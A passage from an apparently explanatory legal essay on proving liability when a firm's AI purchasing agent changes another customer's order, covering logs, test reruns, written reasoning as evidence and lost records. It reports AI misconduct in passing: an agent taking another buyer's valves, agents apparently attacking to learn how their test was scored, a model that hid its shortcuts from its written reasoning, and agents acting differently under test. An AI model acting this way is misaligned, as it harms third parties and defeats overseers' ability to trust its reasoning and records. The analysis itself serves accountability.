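The supplier may also be at fault for running a system in which one customer's agent could change another's order. AB 316 lets Ashby bring evidence of that. If a jury in a negligence case assigned 50 percent of the fault to Ashby, 30 percent to the vendor and 20 percent to the supplier, their shares of the $120,000 would be $60,000, $36,000 and $24,000. In California each of them is liable for the full financial loss, so Birch could collect everything from Ashby, which would then have to pursue the others for their shares.

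### Instructions, logs, tests and reruns

The manager's message is only part of the agent's instructions. The vendor will also have written standing instructions, which Ashby may never have seen, and somebody set the agent's permissions. A limit on which orders the agent could change, or a rule that a person must approve anything unusual, would be good evidence of care. If someone at Ashby switched off such a safeguard because the approvals were slow, that would be evidence of carelessness, and the record would show who did it and when.

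Logs are the best evidence of what happened, especially when they come from more than one company. The supplier's system should show which account changed Birch's order and when. The supplier has no reason to invent a change by Ashby, although it may want to hide its own weak controls. The vendor's log should show each action the agent took and what it had just received from the supplier's system. If the two logs match, a court can be fairly confident in them. The agent's evening summary is weaker evidence than either log because it is another output of the agent, and may leave out a step or describe it wrongly.

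A vendor's pre-release tests are evidence of what it knew and how careful it was, and the number of runs matters. Suppose an expert copies the supplier's system and gives the agent the same task 200 times, and the agent changes another customer's order in six runs, or 3 percent. If Ashby gave it 50 such tasks a year, the chance of at least one changed order was 78 percent. A vendor that had tried the task only 20 times would have seen no errors 54 percent of the time. Twenty clean runs cannot rule out a true error rate as high as 14 percent, so a vendor that relied on them would have a weak defense against the claim that it should have known. With 200 runs, it would almost certainly have found the problem.

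Reruns can also show what difference the instructions made. The expert might replace "cheaply" with "at a normal price" and find one changed order in 200 runs instead of six. That result would not be clear evidence that the wording mattered, because chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven about one time in eight. With 2,000 runs of each version, the same rates would give 10 changed orders instead of 60, which would leave no real doubt.

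Rerunning the agent measures what it tends to do, but cannot by itself show what it did to Birch. The rerun needs a copy of the supplier's system that matches the original as it was that day, including how scarce the valves were, and the vendor must have kept the same version of the model. An agent may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. In the Amazon case, Perplexity argued that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the security risks he described. Smith noted that only one of the examples involved a shopping site, and he found the evidence of harm weak.

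Before a lawsuit, Birch can demand very little of this from Ashby or the vendor. Its own contract may give it a right to the supplier's records, which would be enough to name Ashby's account in a complaint. If the complaint survives, Birch can use discovery against Ashby and a subpoena against the vendor, though each may say that the records belong to the other. On the tool view, Birch needs nothing more. Supporters of the inference view would want discovery to include repeated test runs, because one log cannot show a tendency. Under Bathaee's scheme, Ashby and the vendor would produce the records themselves, because they could not justify what the agent did without them. A company with good logs has reason to produce them anyway, as Yardi did with its source code in *Mach*. Unlike Birch, California's attorney general can issue subpoenas before suing, but the state's complaint about OpenAI's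 answers suggests that this power is limited when a company resists.

### Why written reasoning is imperfect proof of purpose

Many agents write out their reasoning before each action, and the vendor can store the text. This seems to give claimants something they have always lacked in cases about software, a record of the software's reasoning made at the time. American courts would probably admit the text, because the rule against hearsay, which excludes many statements made outside court, covers only statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit applied that principle to a map marker that Google Earth had placed automatically. The jury would then see the text, but lawyers could not cross-examine the agent that wrote it.

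Suppose the agent's reasoning from the day of the alteration includes a note that Birch's order is the quickest source of cheap valves. That is good evidence against a claim that the change was a random fault, and it may support an inference about the goal the vendor trained the agent to pursue, but it is not evidence that the manager wanted Birch to go short. Similarly, after the Hugging Face attack, METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how their test was scored. That might help explain the attack, but nobody would conclude from it that OpenAI's managers had the same motive.

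Now suppose the reasoning contains only a routine comparison of prices, and Ashby offers it as proof that the alteration was an accident. A court should give that evidence much less weight. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly dropped by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

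Training shapes the written reasoning like any other output, and can make it look cleaner without improving the behaviour to the same degree. Even before the penalty had its effect, the model left about one shortcut in nine unmentioned. So text that reveals a bad reason is more informative than text that omits one. How much more depends on the training history, so Birch should ask the vendor whether it ever rewarded or punished the agent for what it wrote. Some vendors also show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so Ashby may not have the full text.

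An expert can sometimes check a stated reason by rerunning the agent without it. If the stated reason for moving the valves is that a discount was about to expire, she can remove the discount from the copied system. If the agent still takes valves from other customers at the same rate, the discount was probably not the reason.

### When the records are unclear

Ashby's vendor might delete its logs after 30 days, and Birch might not learn of the alteration until day 40, when the valves fail to arrive. Nobody would have had reason to expect a lawsuit when the logs were deleted, so Birch could not ask a federal court for a penalty over their loss. Birch would have little evidence beyond the supplier's log, which shows that Ashby's account made the change. The likely result depends on the view taken and on what evidence survives.

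| Evidence | Tool view | Inference view | Explanation view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The manager read the summary and kept the valves** | Ashby loses | Ashby loses | Ashby loses |
| **Ashby had a test report showing the same behaviour, but did not notice this change** | Birch cannot prove intent and needs a negligence claim | A jury might infer that Ashby knowingly accepted such changes | Ashby loses if it left the agent unsupervised |
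| **Full records, and no warning to anyone** | Birch loses | Birch probably loses | Ashby may still lose, because it chose an opaque system and let it act alone |
| **Only the supplier's log survives** | Birch loses | Birch can add reruns and other customers' complaints, and may win | Ashby must justify the change, and probably cannot |

Under the tool view, Birch loses in the last row because the other company's vendor kept no records, even though Birch knows that company's account took its valves. If courts always decided this way, a firm would be safer with an agent that leaves no records. The explanation view reverses that incentive, but in the third row Ashby could have to pay even though it kept every record and had no warning. Ashby's contract may also limit how much it can recover from its vendor.

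In *Moffatt*, Rivers used a narrower method, leaving the burden of proof on the passenger and assuming against the airline only facts it was best placed to prove and had not explained. A court could treat Ashby the same way. Birch would still have to prove that Ashby's account changed the order and what the idle days cost. If Ashby then claimed it had told the agent to leave other customers' orders alone, but produced no instructions or logs, the court would assume it had given no such instruction. The method works less well for proving what a company knew, since a missing log is a poor reason to conclude that a manager read a message. But jurors may still doubt a company that says it gave careful instructions and cannot show them.
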